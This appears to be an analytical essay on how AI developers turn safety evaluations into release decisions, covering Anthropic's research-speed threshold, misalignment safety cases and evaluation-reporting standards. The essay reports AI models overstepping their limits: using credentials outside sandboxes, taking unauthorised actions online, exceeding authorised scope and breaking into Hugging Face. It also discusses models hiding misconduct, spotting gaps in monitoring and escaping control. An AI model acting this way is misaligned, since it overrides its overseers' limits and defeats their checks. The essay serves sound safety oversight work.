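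The choice becomes harder at higher thresholds, where safeguards are more restrictive and simple tests are no longer informative. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in an Anthropic test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). thezvi reports that the model also scored close to the maximum on ExploitBench and solved 341 of 869 tasks in ExploitGym, where some tasks have no solution.

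Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second cyber tier, which requires a model to carry out whole operations autonomously, develop new methods of attack and adapt to keep its access. None of these scores shows whether a model meets that definition. A model could find nearly every known flaw and still be unable to run a long operation, so Anthropic may be right. But thezvi asks, as he did about the biology threshold, what result would have changed that conclusion. For an evaluation to be usable, the developer would need to specify such a result.

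### What developers do with a result

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides.

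The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels for each type of risk. The company tests models against alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches that level, the company must prepare a safety case before public release. This is a written argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and a governance body within the company must approve it.

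Both frameworks use scores to start a process, but neither has a formula for deciding whether safeguards reduce a risk "sufficiently" or to an "acceptable" level. Some judgement is unavoidable because the safeguards, likely attackers and possible damage differ from case to case. But outsiders often cannot tell whether a company applied an existing standard or chose one after seeing the results. thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", although he thinks this usually leads to good decisions.

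A company can release different products based on one set of evaluation results, as Anthropic has done. The filters on Fable 5.2, the public version, block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research. Help Net Security reports that older models answer the blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Organisations that pass Anthropic's checks can use Mythos 5.2 instead.

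This arrangement reduces the burden that a cautious decision places on legitimate users. Anthropic can also adjust the arrangement without changing its view of the model's abilities. In early testing, the filters on Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than those on Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says that they are equally robust. Safeguard evaluations are needed to check that claim, since the fall in blocked requests could come from fewer false alarms, more misses or both.

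Governments can also restrict access to models. In June 2026 the US government limited access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of safety concerns, Hindustan Times reports. It lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added classifiers that could block more hacking tasks, even though the underlying model was just as capable. It later allowed a smaller group of users to return to Mythos 5.

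A developer can also delay or cancel a release. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal alignment tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI authorised.

This was a propensity result, and a framework built only on capability thresholds could have allowed the model's release if the model's safeguards against misuse were good enough. Filters that stop criminals from using a model do little to stop an agent from exceeding its instructions while doing legitimate work for a customer.

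The GPT-6.1 tests were usable in ways that the GPT-4o tests were not. They measured the behaviour that mattered, their results arrived before the release, and OpenAI changed its plans because of them. To judge whether OpenAI followed a rule, a reader would need to know how often the model exceeded its scope and what rate OpenAI had agreed beforehand to accept.

### Did Claude Mythos 5.2 cross the research-speed threshold?

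Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which the company's AI helps it make two years of progress in one. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The fear is that each generation would arrive sooner, leaving less time to check that the next is safe. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

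A number such as 2 is hard to apply because nobody can observe the speed of research directly. Anthropic and METR estimate it partly from the Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many test scores into one measure of a model's ability. They plot the models' AECI scores against time and divide the slope of the recent trend by that of the earlier one. For example, if scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, the ratio is 1.9.

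Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

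METR also spent 11 weeks on its own investigation, with access to internal data and staff. thezvi quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. As of October 2026, METR thought that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The AECI trend alone gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

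Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. thezvi quotes the system card as saying that Anthropic did not believe its internal use of the model was doubling the speed of its research. He reports the company's point estimate that progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Of 100 refits, which repeat the calculation to see how much the answer varies, 32 gave a factor of 2 or more.

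The next day Anthropic amended its S-1, the registration statement that a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. In the passage thezvi quotes, Anthropic says it has determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expects to build rather than on observations of its current models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on an amended S-1, says only that Anthropic may soon reach the threshold. Consistent with the quoted passage, it adds that Anthropic has not found that any current model exceeds the threshold.

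### The case for each reading

Anthropic's card is defensible if the question is what Mythos 5.2 itself does. The best estimate is below 2 and includes progress from every cause, whereas the threshold counts only progress caused by AI. Anthropic described it in the Opus 5 card as a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

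That guess makes a large difference. A factor of 1.88 is a gain of 0.88 over the earlier rate. If AI caused 80 per cent of that gain, or about 0.70, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7. For AI alone to double the rate, the total would have to reach 2.25 (1 + 1/0.8), which is close to the top of Anthropic's interval. The calculation is rough because it adds the effects of the different causes, which may instead multiply each other. Outsiders can do little to check the 80 per cent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

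According to thezvi, METR's estimate of about 1.9 is for an internal system called Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3. He considers the two reasonably close in ability.

thezvi argues that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed. An interval from 1.62 to 2.28 cannot exclude a factor of 2, and the policy applies when Anthropic would "observe or expect" the specified acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing her own reading of its report and Anthropic's policy, also thought that the company had already crossed the threshold.

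It also matters which version of the model is tested. METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The released version is the right one to assess for the risk to the public from hackers. But the risk from faster research arises inside Anthropic, where staff can use stronger versions that customers can't. Withholding Mythos 5.2 from the public would have done little to reduce this risk, so the planned responses focus on security and monitoring.

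The S-1 resolves part of the dispute. Since the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, Anthropic has met its threshold by its own determination, even if the card's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 is correct. The remaining dispute is whether the company should have said so earlier. The card and the filing came out a day apart, and a reader who saw only the card's conclusion about the model would have been misled about whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

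### Why a threshold of 2 did not settle the matter

The policy set a threshold of 2 but did not specify how to treat uncertainty in the estimate. Anthropic could have said in advance that it would act when the point estimate reached 2, when the top of the interval did, or only when the bottom did. With an interval of the same relative width as the one for Mythos 5.2, the second rule would trigger at a point estimate of about 1.65 and the third at about 2.32.

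The most cautious of these rules might already have applied to an earlier model. According to thezvi, the estimate in the system card for a recent Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was about 1.7. The least cautious rule would let Anthropic wait until it was almost certain that it had passed the threshold. That would defeat the purpose of an early warning, because Anthropic would add its protections only after it needed them.

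Other measures of research speed are even harder to use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure given a few months earlier for Mythos 5. The figures came from informal polls and interviews.

Even an accurate productivity figure would not equal the speed-up in research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that if staff worked four times faster, AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast. One reason is that experiments also need computing power, which faster staff do not supply. The conversion is a best guess, and its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was speeding up labour that much. Still, it shows why a survey answer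 of 4, or even 12, does not put a company past a threshold of 2.

By the standards of Gekker and colleagues, the threshold is closely tied to the threat but hard to measure, and well-informed people could not agree on whether Anthropic had exceeded it. A narrower measure would have helped, but a rule for what to do when the interval includes 2 would have helped most.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

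Such a rule can come from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the company has crossed the threshold. If it acts as though it has not, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. If it acts as though it has, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Acting is therefore the better choice when:

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (1 − *p*) / *p*

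If *p* is 32 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1. Anthropic should then act as though it has crossed the threshold if a miss would be more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm.

The share of refits is only a rough substitute for a probability. With 100 random refits, sampling error alone would give a range from about 23 to 41 per cent. More importantly, refits only show how the answer varies within one method, not whether the index is a good measure of research progress or how much of the acceleration AI caused. If the total has to reach 2.25, the probability might be nearer 3 per cent.

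| Probability that the threshold is crossed | Acting is better if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|
| 3% | 32 times a false alarm |
| 23% | 3.3 times |
| 32% | 2.1 times |
| 41% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | the same as a false alarm |

A false alarm would lead Anthropic to tighten its security and monitoring sooner than necessary, which would cost money and might slow its researchers down. Gekker and colleagues add that overly strict evaluations can make people less trusting when a real risk emerges later. But Anthropic expects to cross the threshold anyway, so much of the burden would be doing the same work a few months early.

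A miss would leave models that greatly speed up research without the protections designed for them. If someone stole such a model during that time, Anthropic could not get it back, and an unnoticed flaw could carry over into later models. This is very likely at least 2.1 times as bad as a few months of unnecessary security work, so at a probability of 32 per cent Anthropic should have acted as though it had crossed the threshold. At 3 per cent, the answer would depend on how likely theft or a serious undetected flaw was during those months, and on how much the extra measures would slow the company's work.

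On 5 November, before the release, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If Anthropic introduces the measures planned for this threshold, its verdict on Mythos 5.2 will have affected only their timing.

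## From a test result to a public safety claim

A developer's announcement that a model is safe to release usually combines four claims: the test score, an interpretation of what the score shows about the model, an estimate of the risk the model will pose in use, and a judgment that this risk is acceptable. Each claim after the score depends on assumptions that the test did not check.

The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains all four. Anthropic wrote that on its automated behavioural audit the model was "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior compared to Opus 5", but an improvement over Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. This statement only compares scores in simulated situations.

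To conclude that Mythos 5.1 is more inclined to misbehave than Opus 5, a reader has to assume that the difference is not due to chance, that the grader was equally strict with both models, and that the simulated situations cover the kinds of misconduct that matter. The reader also has to assume that both models behave the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful when models recognise tests.

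Estimating the risk in use requires more premises, because harm also depends on what the model can do, what access people give it and whether anyone would catch a mistake. IST notes that Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model to date and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both descriptions can be true. Suppose a new model takes a harmful action half as often per task as the old one, but people give it three times as many tasks and each harmful action does twice as much damage. The expected harm is then three times as high (0.5 × 3 × 2).

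Risk estimates also tend to assume that safeguards are switched on. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on its contractors' traffic until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Even a flawless evaluation of the filters would not have applied to the 133 million chats that ran without them.

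Anthropic took its "low" risk rating for Mythos 5.1 from its August 2026 risk report. Whether a low risk is acceptable also depends on how much risk the public should bear in return for the model's benefits. Anthropic's risk reports cover both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add to what other companies' models already pose. A release can look reasonable on one measure and reckless on the other, and no test can settle which measure should count.

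### Scores without a stated link to the conclusion

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website on AI companies' safety practices, argued that developers' reports mostly failed to support their claims about dangerous capabilities. The reports gave scores and a conclusion but usually did not explain how the scores led to the conclusion.

OpenAI's biology testing of its o3 model is his clearest case. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation. On the other three, OpenAI's models matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have put them at its High level. It did not explain why models with expert-level scores had not yet reached that level,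 or what result would have changed its conclusion.

OpenAI may still have been right, because a model can answer written questions better than an expert and still be unable to guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work. But OpenAI would have had to say that this was true of o3 and support it, for instance with an uplift study, because otherwise the published scores are a reason to worry about the model.

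The other companies' reports had similar gaps. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the model to human experts, so readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert, or safe even if it was stronger. Anthropic ruled out dangerous hacking ability in Claude Opus 4 without making its reasoning clear. It wrote that the model generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them.

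Stein-Perlman also thought that poor elicitation made many scores too low. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research ability, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for Sonnet 3.6. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

Anthropic had explained in its card that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because their infrastructure differed, and that it aimed to reduce those differences. The infrastructure may be why the scores differ, but knowing this doesn't help a reader decide which score is closer to what the model can do.

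Anthropic said it redacted parts of its risk update on Mythos Preview to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. Those are good reasons for withholding test questions or methods that got dangerous answers out of a model, but weak reasons for not saying which test result would change a decision. A criminal would gain little, for example, from learning that a company would tighten its safeguards if biology reports scored 5 out of 10 for feasibility.

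Anthropic's later reports answer part of the criticism. Its August 2026 risk report used CoBench, which tests whether models can find the root cause of problems the company had already solved. The test excludes problems that Mythos Preview handles reliably. An internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. Readers can dispute that figure, but they know which result would count against Anthropic's conclusion. When thezvi read the Mythos 5.2 card in November, he was still asking for such a figure for biology and hacking.

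### Declaring the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed that regulators make developers fill these gaps. A developer that uses evaluations to argue that its model is safe would have to publish and justify each assumption behind the argument. Independent experts would then judge the justifications. The developer could withhold details that would alert malicious actors to new threats.

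For a model that already exists, the main assumptions are that testers have adequately elicited its capabilities, that the test tasks stand in for the real harm, and that the developer has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify all three for misuse, but they see no clear way to do so for a model that acts on its own, because it may find ways to cause harm that no one has noticed.

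Claims about future models also depend on warning signs appearing early enough for the developer to act. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can predict how much warning there will be, if any. They are more hopeful about evaluators tracking what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and changes in training. Forecasts based on those inputs would need a track record to be trusted, and they don't have one yet.

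Under the proposal, development should stop if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer cannot adequately justify its assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart say developers can't justify several of these assumptions today, so a regulator that applied the rule strictly would halt work on the most advanced models until the science improved. People who think catastrophe is likely may welcome that, but a government that wants development to continue won't adopt the rule. Barnett and Thiergart also don't say what counts as adequate justification, beyond asking that assumptions about high-risk systems hold "with very high probability".

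A regulator could require the list of assumptions without the automatic halt. Even this weaker rule would have made OpenAI explain in writing why o3's expert-level answers did not amount to meaningful help for a novice, and biologists could then have disputed the explanation.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that divides its main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Google DeepMind requires one at its critical capability levels. If a critic shows that one of the smaller claims is false, readers can see how much of the argument depended on it.

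Anthropic tried this for misalignment in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of its deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman described how his team defended a few dozen small claims rather than three big ones, then wrote a couple of pages on each of nine routes to harm, explaining how the evidence fitted together.

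An argument with this structure can still be weak. For example, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The structure makes such a judgment easier to reach and explain.

### The misalignment argument of August 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report divides its misalignment argument into eight claims. Apart from honest mistakes, it counts a model's internal processing as misaligned if the processing could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

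The argument divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in situations narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

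Adding the three results gives the risk that the argument mainly covers. thezvi observes that the formula is true by definition, but that nobody can measure the quantities in it. Anthropic argues instead that enough of them are low. The table lists the eight claims and the main support for each.

| Claim | Main support | Tests or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Poor results when models try to reason or act without leaving visible signs | Mostly tests |
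| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed misconduct, which Anthropic interprets as models trying to complete their tasks | Observation, with judgement about motives |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with similar earlier models, experiments and alignment tests | Tests, with judgement that the results carry over |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | The same kinds of evidence, with less confidence, and the number of things a model would have to get right | Mostly judgement |
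| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring of models in use | Monitoring data and judgement |
| 6. Safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Expected effect of the same safeguards | Judgement |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | A search for routes to catastrophe that produced eight | Judgement |
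| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose is low | The difficulty of doing it undetected and the lack of a motive | Judgement |

The first claim matters most because a model would need covert capabilities to get around the checks that Anthropic uses to notice and correct misconduct. Anthropic has seen no severe misconduct, which is good evidence that there is none if models lack these capabilities, but weak evidence if they have them. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models had them.

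As an invented example, suppose that if models cannot hide misconduct, there is a 1 per cent chance of severe pervasive misalignment and a 30 per cent chance that Anthropic would fail to stop the resulting catastrophe. The overall chance of a catastrophe is then 0.3 per cent. If models can hide misconduct, suppose the two figures are 10 and 90 per cent, which gives 9 per cent. Someone who is 90 per cent confident that models cannot hide misconduct should then estimate the risk at about 1.2 per cent (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 9). More than three-quarters of that risk comes from the possibility that they can. Modest doubt about this one claim can therefore matter more than further evidence for the other claims.

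The support for the first claim also relies on tests more than any other part of the argument does, and a model that could hide misconduct might hide that ability in tests. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true of current models but will become less true over time.

The evidence on known misalignment was incomplete because, when Anthropic published the report, it had not reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by AISI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, attributed the summer's incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. That willingness makes the idea that the models were only trying to finish their tasks less reassuring, though it does not refute the claim,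 which concerns catastrophic harm.

Anthropic gives several reasons to doubt that its model has pervasive misalignment that it failed to detect. Its earlier models were similar and showed no sign of it. When its researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, the behaviour was not subtle, so they would expect to notice it in an ordinary model. Anthropic also thinks its training is unlikely to have fitted models to its alignment tests. thezvi is less sure, because a company that knows what it will measure tends to optimise for that measure. Claude's review of the report, which Anthropic requested and included in it, contains the same objection.

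The argument is weaker for misalignment that appears only in narrow circumstances, and thezvi summarises it as mostly an appeal to experience. He also doubts that such misalignment is less dangerous, because its trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

Anthropic's case for prevention depends on four claims: a model trying to do serious harm would probably have to try many times, some attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then step in. One monitor checks a 25 per cent sample of the coding steps in which a model might do something with a serious effect. If this were the only check and it caught every attempt in its sample, the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts would be about 94 per cent (1 − 0.75¹⁰). If a later filter discarded 60 per cent of the genuine alarms, that chance would fall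 to about 65 per cent, and the chance of catching a single attempt would be 10 per cent.

That calculation assumes that the model cannot tell which steps Anthropic will check. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in its monitoring, and that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, none mentioned these. That is useful evidence, but it again depends on the models not hiding what they know.

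Pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is harder to stop, as thezvi points out, because it would already have escaped the checks meant to find it. Anthropic says only that prevention is "somewhat likely" in this case, so it relies mainly on such misalignment being unlikely.

The eight routes to catastrophe on Anthropic's list include sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code or training data to help future misaligned models, escaping the company's control, and undermining decisions in other AI companies or governments. thezvi objects that ruling out these eight does not rule out a danger that Anthropic failed to imagine. He cites an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Much of the harm was a side effect of what the agents were trying to do, whereas Anthropic's threat model focuses on harm that a model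 intends.

The last claim, about deliberately engineered misalignment, limits how low the overall risk rating can be. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that recent cybersecurity incidents had led Anthropic to raise the rating to "low". According to thezvi, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". But Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low", and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so "low" is the lowest rating the argument can support, even if every claim in it is true. thezvi would be inclined to call the risk "medium", and it is hard to prove him or Anthropic wrong because nobody has strictly defined these words.

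### "Safer than its predecessor"

A developer can show that one model scored better than another without defining "low", but the result depends on which models and tests it chooses. In Anthropic's audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved better than its predecessor, Mythos 5, but slightly worse than Opus 5, which came out between the two. The Mythos 5.1 card gives both comparisons, but an advertisement would have room for only one, and Anthropic could truthfully have used either.

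The overall audit score also combines different kinds of behaviour. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was quicker to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. However, it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. A bank worried about fraudsters and a software company worried about careless agents could reasonably disagree about which model is safer.

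Some comparisons between models rely on an earlier safety argument. Anthropic concluded in its card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. If that stronger model was safe to release, Opus 4.8 probably was too, provided that it had the same safeguards and was no more likely to misbehave. But the stronger model was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. The comparison therefore helps determine whether Opus 4.8 created a new danger, but it cannot show by itself that the public should have a model of that ability.

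A claim that behaviour has not changed can hide a rise in risk. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". But Mythos 5 was more capable, so a similar rate of misaligned behaviour could do more harm.

### Small changes that add up

New models now appear so often that developers save work by reporting only what has changed since the last full argument. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2. According to thezvi, it found that the model had stronger covert capabilities than before, which also weakened the arguments against unknown misalignment. It left the other five claims unchanged and kept its conclusion, reasoning that more than one argument was enough on its own to support it.

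Relying on several arguments can be a good defence. If three independent arguments each have an 80 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all three fail is only 0.8 per cent (0.2³). But if there is a 10 per cent chance that models can hide misconduct, and all three arguments would fail in that case, the chance that all three fail is at least 10 per cent. Anthropic's arguments also depend heavily on models being unable to hide misconduct. Of the changes it reported, the one in covert capabilities was therefore the strongest reason to reassess the whole case.

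thezvi worries that reporting only changes encourages a company to keep an old argument after it has stopped being convincing, because each change looks small enough to dismiss. The statistics of testing make this worse. Suppose each new model fails 0.5 percentage points more often than the last on a test of 1,000 items, and the rate climbs from 2 to 4.5 per cent over five releases. With a fresh set of items each time, the gap between neighbouring models never has a *z* above about 0.8, so the developer can truthfully report after every release that it found no significant change. The gap between the first and last models has a *z* of about 3.2.

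Anthropic's risk ratings over ten months show how hard such drift is to follow in words, because a reader can't tell from them whether the estimated risk grew by 10% or tenfold. In October 2025 its pilot report rated the risk as very low. Its update on Mythos Preview called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The summary of the Mythos 5 card said "low" until 25 June 2026, when Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the section on alignment. In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low" and retroactively changed its February rating from "very low" to "low" as well.

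A developer can guard against drift by comparing each new model with a fixed earlier one as well as with its immediate predecessor, and by stating when the old argument stops applying. In the full pilot report, for example, Anthropic (2025) extended its argument to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Rewriting the whole argument at regular intervals also helps, and is the strongest reason to publish periodic risk reports alongside system cards.

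### Two wordings of one result

An unsound announcement of the Mythos 5.1 result might read:

> Claude Mythos 5.1 is safer than its predecessor, and our tests show that the risk of catastrophe is low.

The first half turns an audit score into a general claim about safety and leaves out the less flattering comparison with Opus 5. The second half credits tests with a conclusion that rests largely on judgement. A sound version would keep the score apart from the risk rating, name the main assumption and include a result that would change the company's mind. The limit of one half in this example is invented:

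> In our automated audit, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. It cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The audit does not measure the risk of catastrophe. We judge that risk low, mainly because we believe our models cannot hide serious misconduct from us. We will withdraw that rating if a model completes more than half of the harmful tasks in our monitoring tests without being caught.

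## What safety reports contain

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a short document called a model card with every trained model. The card would describe the model's intended uses and data, and report how well the model worked for different groups of people. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) explains why the template fits today's general-purpose models poorly. The template has a section on ethical considerations but no dedicated place for safety tests, and it does not require developers to link each claimed ability to a particular test, prompt and metric.

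Reports have since become much longer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 had 150 pages in November 2025 (dave.engineer, *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card*, 2025). The card for Opus 4.6 had 212 pages three months later (ypyl, *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, 2026), and by June 2026 the joint card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319. OpenAI writes less, and thezvi, after reading two of Anthropic's cards, called OpenAI's card for GPT 5.5 "stingy" in *GPT 5.5*.

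### What readers need to interpret or repeat a test

Accurate figures can seem to conflict if readers don't know what the testers counted. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside its sandbox in 3.1 per cent of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. In the Siren results that Anthropic published the same month, recent Claude models ranged from 21 to 32 per cent, but that count also included failed attempts and looking outside the sandbox.

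To repeat a test, a researcher needs the questions, the exact model version, the prompts, the grader and the limits on the model's output. Even with all these details, readers may still not know whether a score of 60 per cent on a virology test, for example, is alarming. They need to know which danger the test is about, how well human experts do on it, and what score would have changed the developer's conclusion.

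In 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a six-part reporting standard that covers both needs for chemical and biological benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks).

| Part of STREAM | What a report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger the test concerns, any score that would rule the danger in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how the grading criteria were made, who or what graded the answers, and any check on the grading |
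| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the methods used to bring out the model's ability |
| Performance | Average or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts were recruited and how they scored, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would prove it wrong, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements |

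*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers independently marked each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three researchers then settled the disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. They counted a detail withheld for security reasons as reported if an outside party had vouched for it.

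The full checklist has 28 items, but some are alternatives, such as separate questions for human and AI graders, so the study gives its totals out of 23. Of those 23 items, 16 were met at least partially by at least one report, and 8 were met fully by at least one. No single report came close to meeting that many.

| | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert score on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
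| Labelled confidence interval on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Sample question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| A specific result that would overturn the conclusion | No | No | No |
| Items at least partially satisfied | At most 11 of 23 for any test | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

Companies could easily improve on the first two rows, because each already published something that another left out. The next three rows are among the seven items that no report satisfied. Companies understandably withhold sample questions, because a published question may be dangerous or end up in a later model's training data. But a developer can publish one question with the dangerous details blacked out and keep the rest of the test private.

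Anthropic's report on Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps involved in making them. Without a sample question, readers could not tell whether a typical question asked for a textbook fact or a plan for solving a problem, which would be very different reasons for concern. The report also gave no confidence interval, which mattered because a score near 50 per cent on 33 questions has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

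Small differences in method can hide progress. The virology test, made by the nonprofit SecureBio, measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 per cent. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended method, in which the model must select every correct option. On this harder version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work, but the two may have scored the same only because the easier version had become saturated.

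Leaving out human scores can have a similar effect. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison isn't perfect, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, but it gives readers a much better idea of the model's ability than the original chart, which compared the model only with other Gemini models.

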